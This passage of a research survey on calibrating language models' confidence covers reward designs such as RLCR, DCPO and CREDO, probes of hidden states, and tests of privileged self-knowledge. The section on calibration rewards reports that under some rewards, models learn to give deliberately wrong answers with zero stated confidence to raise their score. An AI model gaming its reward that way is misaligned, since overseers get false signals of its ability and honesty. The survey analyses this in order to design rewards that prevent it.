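| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were far off. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 with more varied training data suggests that such data helps on unfamiliar tasks too.

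P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without supporting documents. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On math problems, good hints raised P(IK). Hints leading to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

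### A thousand marked answers

Marking answers can be expensive, especially when it takes an expert. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, measured how many marked answers a model needs. They fine-tuned base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on up to 20,000 of the models' own answers, each marked right or wrong. The fine-tuned model reads a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is correct, so its output is a trained version of P(True).

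On MMLU questions without answer options, training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat prompting and repeated sampling. It worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and adding more answers helped less after about 5,000.

During training, Kapoor and colleagues penalised the model for drifting away from the original model's predictions. On average, the penalty cut calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It therefore mainly brought the stated probabilities closer to the actual rate of right answers, and hardly improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

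The estimates remained reliable on subjects almost absent from the training data, such as the social sciences. They also transferred between multiple-choice and open questions, though less well from multiple-choice to open. On SelfAware, fine-tuned models gave lower probabilities of being right on the unanswerable questions than prompted models did.

The study also tested whether such probabilities affect people. The 181 participants agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high, but largely ignored confidence scores generated at random. Seeing the scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

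In this method, the original model writes the answer and a fine-tuned copy gives the probability. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that does both, but they point out that its answers would change as it learned, so the marked answers used to train it would go out of date. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores new answers throughout training.

### A reward for honest probabilities

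Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer and state their confidence in the same reply. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

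R = z − (c − z)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one loses c². If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The subtracted term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40. The average reward for an honest report is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward depended on correctness alone, the average would be 0.7 whatever confidence the model stated.

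This reward is related to Terven and colleagues' threshold rule, which gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Suppose we pick τ at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated *c*, and count its answer only if *c* is above τ. A right answer then scores c − c²/2 on average and a wrong one −c²/2, which is half the RLCR reward in each case. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves more generally that averaging the similar rule by Kalai and colleagues over thresholds, with any weighting, gives a reward under which a model never gains by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose.

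Other rewards encourage deliberate errors. If the reward is only −(c − z)², a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues used this reward on a model already trained for accuracy, both its accuracy and its calibration error fell to zero.

Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic one creates a similar incentive. An honest report then earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative when *p* is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next. The model gave an invalid answer nearly every time under the logarithmic reward, but under RLCR it made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right.

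The logarithmic reward did not cause such a collapse on ordinary questions, where accuracy fell only slightly. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions* reports that models did learn to answer some questions wrongly on practical datasets when this earned a higher reward. Even RLCR's reward can encourage deliberate wrong answers if the squared term counts double. An honest model with a 20% chance of being right would then expect to lose 0.12, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

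Rewards that favour honesty can still differ in which mistakes they penalise most. One reward from the same paper is *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. With *p* at 0.7, saying 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 compared with an honest report, and saying 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. In the paper's experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models.

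### Familiar and new questions

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Damani and colleagues trained one version on mathematics and another on HotpotQA questions, sometimes removing the paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the correctness-trained model's answers. The table gives results on the kind of questions used in training and averages over datasets the models had not trained on.

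| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| With separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| **Six new datasets, after HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| With separate judge | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
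| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| With separate judge | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| **Five new datasets, after mathematics** | | | | |
| Correctness reward | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| With separate judge | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

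On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model was almost completely certain of every answer, so its calibration error equals its failure rate. Stating 63%, its accuracy, every time would have reduced that error to zero and its Brier score to 0.23, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Learning an average success rate could therefore account for most of RLCR's improvement, but not for the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

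Another model in the study does seem to have learned little more than its average accuracy. The researchers further trained the correctness-trained model with a calibration reward applied only to its analysis and stated confidence. Calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, the same as for stating 62% every time.

The model trained for correctness already had much of the information that RLCR teaches a model to state. Its average token probability for the answer was badly calibrated, but had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. On the new datasets, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.68 against 0.60.

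RLCR's gains on new questions depended on the training data. After training on mathematics, the model's Brier score on other subjects was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 51%. A model can also look well calibrated on average by chance. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it always states a confidence of 85% to 100% and happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

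The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The results with Qwen3-8B, a newer model, were weaker on the training task. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58. On new datasets, calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

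### The same few numbers

Two studies from 2026 found that models trained this way still use very few confidence values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and counted about 15 distinct values on mathematics problems and 12 on programming tasks. Right and wrong answers often shared a value, so no cutoff could separate them.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how the model states its confidence before reinforcement learning. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model was 39.1%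 less accurate on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

As with refusals, reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually writes. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the push towards a confidence value is the probability of sampling that value multiplied by its advantage over the model's average reward. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but writes 0.9 in 99% of its replies and 0.3 in the other 1%. The push towards 0.3 is then 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.0036. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the push towards 0.3 would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times stronger. The model that almost always writes 0.9 therefore learns more slowly, even though it has more room to improve.

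This may explain why Damani and colleagues saw a different pattern. Their RLCR model used the whole range of confidence values on HotpotQA, but they started from a base model and removed needed paragraphs from many of the training questions. They had less success with Qwen3-8B, the same model in which the other two studies found bunched confidence values. The studies also used different questions, so the starting model is only one possible cause.

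Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40 times out of 50, right answers have a target of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4. Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that the model gets used to stating all of them. The model learns from the confidence targets of wrong answers but does not imitate their reasoning. Across 16 tests, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

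Damani and colleagues had already found some benefit from supervised training before RLCR. They fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, then trained it with RLCR in mathematics. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and calibration error fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The examples contained no confidence values, so a wider range of numbers can't fully explain these gains. Accuracy on new datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model often put an irrelevant number where the answer should go. Adding a warning against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

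### When calibration costs accuracy

RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is both accurate and honest about its confidence, but the model may still have to lose some accuracy during training to get there. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the two goals can conflict. Their proof assumes that each complete reply has a fixed confidence, so a model can become less confident only by writing its confident replies less often. If those replies are also right more often than the others, an overconfident model that lowers its average confidence will become less accurate.

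The amount of accuracy lost with RLCR varies between experiments. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B got 32.8% right with RLCR and 40.0% with a correctness reward. Over five mathematics tests, the gap was only 0.9 points. Damani and colleagues found gaps of 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 in mathematics, and Fan and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points in the run shown in the table below.

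A model can avoid the conflict if it learns to change its stated confidence without changing its answer. Ma and colleagues therefore separate the two rewards in their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation). The reward for correctness affects only the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration affects only the stated confidence. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer is right with the share of right answers among the eight that the model wrote to the same question.

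Over the five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error rose to 0.258. The full DCPO method also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78 on MATH-500, 0.91 against 0.82 on the 2024 AIME, and 0.95 against 0.62 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME comparisons are less reliable because each set has only 30 problems.

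DCPO's calibration reward can favour overconfidence, unlike RLCR's, because it penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target instead of the squared difference. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. Right answers then have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. Stating 0.85 gives an average penalty of 0.15, while stating the true 0.7 gives 0.21. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* likewise notes that this reward doesn't necessarily encourage calibration.

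### Reading confidence from the probabilities

Fan and colleagues argue that the problem is having the model write a number at all. When a model writes "0.9", the user cannot see whether 0.8 was almost as likely. The researchers recovered this information by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This average reflected the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than the written number did. For Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning, it raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.640 to 0.772, though calibration error stayed very high. For the correctness-trained version, AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.886.

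Their own method, CREDO, replaces the number with two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is

c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

If the model gives "high" a probability of 0.6 and "low" 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Because this value can vary smoothly, training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to write a better number by chance. The training penalty is the squared difference between this confidence and a target like DCPO's. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake, when it trains the model to answer.

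The table compares the methods on seven sets of mathematics problems, with one training run of Qwen3-8B per method. The last row is for a model trained only for correctness, with a small classifier added.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 0.474 | 0.640 | 0.455 |
| Correctness reward | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.179 |
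| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.181 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 | 0.195 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| Correctness reward with classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.111 |

CREDO was the best on every measure. DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, but its calibration error was higher than RLCR's, whereas Ma and colleagues had found it to be lower with the same model and training problems. The two studies used different prompts, training lengths and test problems, so small differences between these methods may not carry over to other settings.

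CREDO's confidence took 372 distinct values on mathematics, against 22 for DCPO, so a user can choose much more precisely which answers to accept. In the most confident half of each model's answers, CREDO got 98.6% right, DCPO 95.8% and RLCR 95.2%. CREDO also did well on an unfamiliar kind of task. After training on programming, it had a Brier score of 0.142 on mathematics, compared with 0.186 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO.

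Both parts of the method contributed. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through rewards, AUROC was still 0.869, but calibration error rose to 0.262. Without the extra weight on surprising results, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1%.

The classifier in the last row played no part in training the model to answer, yet it had an AUROC of 0.902 and a calibration error of 0.106, close to CREDO's results and much better than those of RLCR or DCPO. Most of CREDO's advantage over those two methods in estimating confidence could therefore be obtained from a model trained only to answer correctly.

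## What a model learns when it is trained to judge its own accuracy

When training improves a model's confidence estimates, the model may have learned to report how strongly it favors an answer, which subjects it is weak in, or which questions are hard for any model. These can be hard to tell apart on a test that resembles the training data. Yax and colleagues examined what the confidence estimates track as the test questions become less like the training data.

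### Ten models predicting their own accuracy

The experiments used ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, so that errors would mostly reflect missing knowledge.

The researchers tested on topics they had kept out of training. The academic test questions covered computer science, history and philosophy, and the medical ones covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number.

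A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. To predict this, the researchers added adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights) and a linear probe at the end of the network. The system made its prediction before the model answered, as in the earlier work on P(IK).

Before training, the percentages the models gave as their chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model and dataset.

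The comparison exaggerates what training achieved, because it compares a percentage written in words with the output of a probe. The untrained models also received the request as plain text, without the chat format meant for the tuned ones, and could reply with only five tokens. They may have had more information about their accuracy than the 0.04 suggests.

### Firm answers and right answers

Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with output consistency, which they define as

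consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, M is the number of options and H is the entropy. Entropy is 0 if one option has all the probability and log M if all options are equally likely, so consistency runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and log 4 is 1.386. Consistency is therefore 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88, while accuracy is 0.01. The table compares this case with three others.

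| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

On the medical test topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its plot against accuracy was U-shaped. Confidence was high where the model reliably chose the right option, lower at intermediate accuracy, and high again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero. This is because confidence follows consistency, which the table shows is high at both extremes of accuracy.

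The confidence also never fell below 25%, the score for guessing, although accuracy was lower than that on many questions. We should expect this if the model can't distinguish its wrong firm answers from its right ones. Suppose it gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three on a group of questions, and its top option is right 80% of the time. Its average accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78. Training penalised squared error, which is smallest if the model predicts 0.78 for every question in the group. To predict less than 25%, the model would need to identify questions on which its top option was probably wrong.

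We can't tell from these correlations whether training produced a better guide to accuracy than consistency, which anyone with the option probabilities can calculate without training. Given correlations of 0.94 and 0.81, the correlation between consistency and accuracy could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96.

The pattern reversed on arithmetic problems with four options. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so it was low even on problems where the model reliably chose a wrong option. Averaged over the ten models, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than its correlation with consistency on arithmetic, and 0.12 lower on the academic and medical questions.

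### Familiar and distant questions

The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the other tests were to theirs. A model trained on two-digit multiplication and one-digit addition is well prepared for one-digit multiplication, whereas training on pharmacology does little to prepare it for ophthalmology. Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets to check whether this explained the difference.

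Models trained on arithmetic made judgments that followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. After training on academic or medical questions, models' judgments followed consistency on all questions, including arithmetic. The arithmetic result therefore depends on training on similar problems, not just on the questions being arithmetic.

The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents similar texts by similar lists of numbers. As this distance grew, the confidence tended to move from accuracy towards consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains some of the variation between questions but leaves much of it unexplained.

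On academic and medical questions, the models' confidence first followed consistency on both training and test topics. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the test topics. The later stage therefore looks more like memorising past results than learning to detect errors. For this experiment, the medical models went through their training data eight times instead of once, which encourages memorisation. On arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency almost from the start, on both training and test problems.

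Yax and colleagues also retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network, because a probe at the end sits next to the option probabilities and might simply read consistency from them. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, but on arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the model produces its answer, while tracking accuracy seems to need the later layers.

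The adapters make the results harder to interpret. They only predict accuracy, and a model that uses them can no longer answer questions, so in effect a modified copy is judging the original. Training on 108,000 arithmetic problems might also have made the copy better at arithmetic than the original, which would help it spot the original's mistakes. The models are also far smaller than current frontier models, and the researchers compressed them to fit on a single chip. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might learn something different.

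### Questions that are hard for everyone

Yax and colleagues compare a model's ability to track its own accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. The observer might need to know very little about that particular model, because some questions are hard for nearly every model.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that combines easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe could predict the model's mistakes on this test very well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore scores a probe only on how much it improves on a predictor that uses the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

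Seo and colleagues made a similar comparison with their small text encoder, which sees only the question, and repeated it on topics left out of training. The table shows how well three methods predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly on ParaRel. The last method uses the model's token probabilities when it is told to answer in one word.

| | AUROC, familiar topics | AUROC, new topics |
|---|---|---|
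| Question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On new topics, the question-only predictor did little better than chance. The probe also lost much of its accuracy, but its lead over the question-only predictor grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that the probe had some information about the model as well as the question. On a dataset of longer answers, however, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

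The one-word probabilities did worst on familiar topics and best on new ones. Like consistency, they measure how concentrated the model's answer is, so this fits the finding that consistency transfers better than accuracy tracking. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) had already found, similarly, that probes trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning worked better on new tasks than probes trained to predict whether the answer was correct.

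Hidden states also contain information about how hard problems are for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the model answered. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people find a problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model itself solved it. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 for competition mathematics, where the difficulty ratings came from people, and 0.58 for school mathematics, where they came from other language models' attempts. Noise in the model-based ratings may explain part of the gap. Still, a probe that seems to predict whether a model will succeed could be relying largely on how hard the problem looks to anyone.

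Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model of 2.6 billion weights on logic problems. A probe used the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in replies that had not yet stated an answer, to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

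On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe, so question difficulty could explain much of the probe's success. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. A separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the information was largely visible in the text. The same test gave no clear result on school mathematics.

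### A model's own states and another model's

If a model has privileged access to its own accuracy, it should predict that accuracy better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning language models to predict whether they or another model would answer MMLU questions correctly. The table shows the AUROC of the two largest, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, when they saw only the question and when they also saw the answer.

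| Predictor | Model it predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were correct slightly better than Llama did, and much better when it saw the answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and that stronger models tend to predict correctness better, whichever model gave the answers.

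Qwen's greater strength could hide a small advantage for self-prediction, but averaging over the two models cancels out the difference in strength. When they saw only the question, the models had an average AUROC of 0.755 when predicting themselves and about 0.743 when predicting each other. In two pairs of smaller models, the advantages for self-prediction were 0.005 and 0.009. All three differences favour self-prediction but are small enough to be noise. When the predictors also saw the answer, predicting the other model worked better on average, probably because a model is worse at detecting errors in its own answers.

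Training on other models' records also helped. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on its own record predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835, while a copy trained on the records of eight models, including its own, scored 0.867. The second copy had about eight times as many examples, but seven eighths of them concerned other models. In a version given the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

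Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can miss privileged information, because models so often succeed and fail on the same questions that a probe on one model can usually predict whether the other will be right. They therefore trained probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't train on these questions alone, because a probe could then have learned to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite.

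A model's own states predicted its accuracy on factual questions better than other models' states did in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, but they had no advantage on mathematics. This is probably because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it comes from recall.

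But the advantage is small. The figure of about 5% in the first section is a share of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect score. When the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the comparison, the largest difference in AUROC on facts was 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.081 at the best layer. Judging by their figures, probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. So even a probe with access to the model's own states could barely predict which of these questions the model would get right.

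The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so a probe used to predict Gemma's success from Llama's hidden states, for example, can be misled by information about Llama's own success. This could account for part of the gap. But it could happen only if Llama's states contained information specific to Llama, so the result would still be evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information.

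Much of the rest probably comes from the model's familiarity with the people and things in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the factual datasets kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing. A famous name is probably familiar to every model, so this part of the signal may not be private to the model.

Sometimes another model can judge a model's answers better than the model itself can. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Consistency can't distinguish these errors from correct answers, and the model's hidden states were less useful for detecting them than for detecting other errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.92 for errors that varied between samples but 0.79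 for repeated ones. Adding the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B, which had read the same answers, raised the AUROC for repeated errors to 0.87.

The model's own states added almost nothing to those of a large enough outside model. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors, a probe on its own states scored 0.825, one on Llama3.1-70B's states scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. The larger model may have known the right answers more often, but models with only 3 billion weights also helped a little. Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

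Repeated errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, which included models with up to 72 billion weights, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the largest models than in the smallest, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

### Whether consistency counts as self-knowledge

There is a good case that a model which can report its own consistency knows something about itself. Consistency depends on the model as well as the question, since two models can be equally accurate on a question but differ in how consistently they answer it. Reporting consistency is also useful, because the model can warn the user when its answer would change if the user asked again.

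Yax and colleagues call this first-person metacognition. They argue that a model has no access to the truth except through its own beliefs, so how firmly it holds them may be its best general estimate of their accuracy. They compare this with a 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, in which people's confidence about what they saw followed their self-consistency (how likely they were to give the same answer again) more closely than their accuracy. Self-consistency is related to how concentrated a model's probabilities are, but it isn't the same quantity.

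The confidence that models state without special training may also reflect whether they will stand by an answer more than whether it is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models, including GPT-4o, answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and chose whether to show them to a user or withdraw them. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence ratings given in words predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. In every combination, they predicted the later choice better, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

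This could happen even if the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, as long as the models based their choice on the same estimates. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, which it can report accurately even when the answer is wrong.

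The argument against counting accurate reports of consistency as self-knowledge is that users want to know whether an answer is correct. A model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option can report its consistency perfectly and still fail to recognize that the option is wrong. If self-knowledge means knowing where one's knowledge ends, consistency is only indirect evidence of it, and that evidence fails for the errors a model makes most consistently.

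A model's consistency isn't obviously private information either, because anyone can estimate it by asking the model the same question repeatedly. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) would require a comparison with another model that has the same external information before calling this introspection. Yax and colleagues didn't make that comparison, so another model might predict equally well which questions Qwen will answer inconsistently.

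It is also unclear whether the reported confidence comes from the model itself. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, it came from a probe attached to a copy of the model that could no longer answer questions. Kirin makes the related point that reading information from a model's hidden states with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

A model that reports its consistency therefore has self-knowledge, but only of how it distributes its answers, which is less than knowing whether it is right. We can explain this knowledge without assuming privileged access. A fairer test of privileged access would train one model to predict another's consistency on unfamiliar topics, using the same questions and records, and compare its predictions with the second model's predictions about itself. The test should include questions on which the two models differ in consistency, since agreement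 could hide any advantage the second model has in predicting itself, as it does for accuracy.

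## Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Asking a model to predict its own answers tests privileged access more directly than asking it whether those answers are right, because the answers depend only on the model and its prompt, while their correctness also depends on the facts. Researchers can check each prediction by running the model.

### Two models and one record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they quoted the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the rest of the question and respond to the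 quoted prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always names the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers. They tested it on six datasets it had not trained on, but asked it to predict the same properties. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

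A model could do this by learning patterns in the record, which an outsider could learn too. As a cross-model control, the researchers therefore trained a second model on the first one's answers, using the same number of examples. Fine-tuning on a behavioural record also changes the behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found, so the second model learned from the answers the first gave after its own training. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B.

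| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

On average, the models predicted their own behaviour about 15 percentage points better than they predicted each other's. GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain this, because Llama also predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

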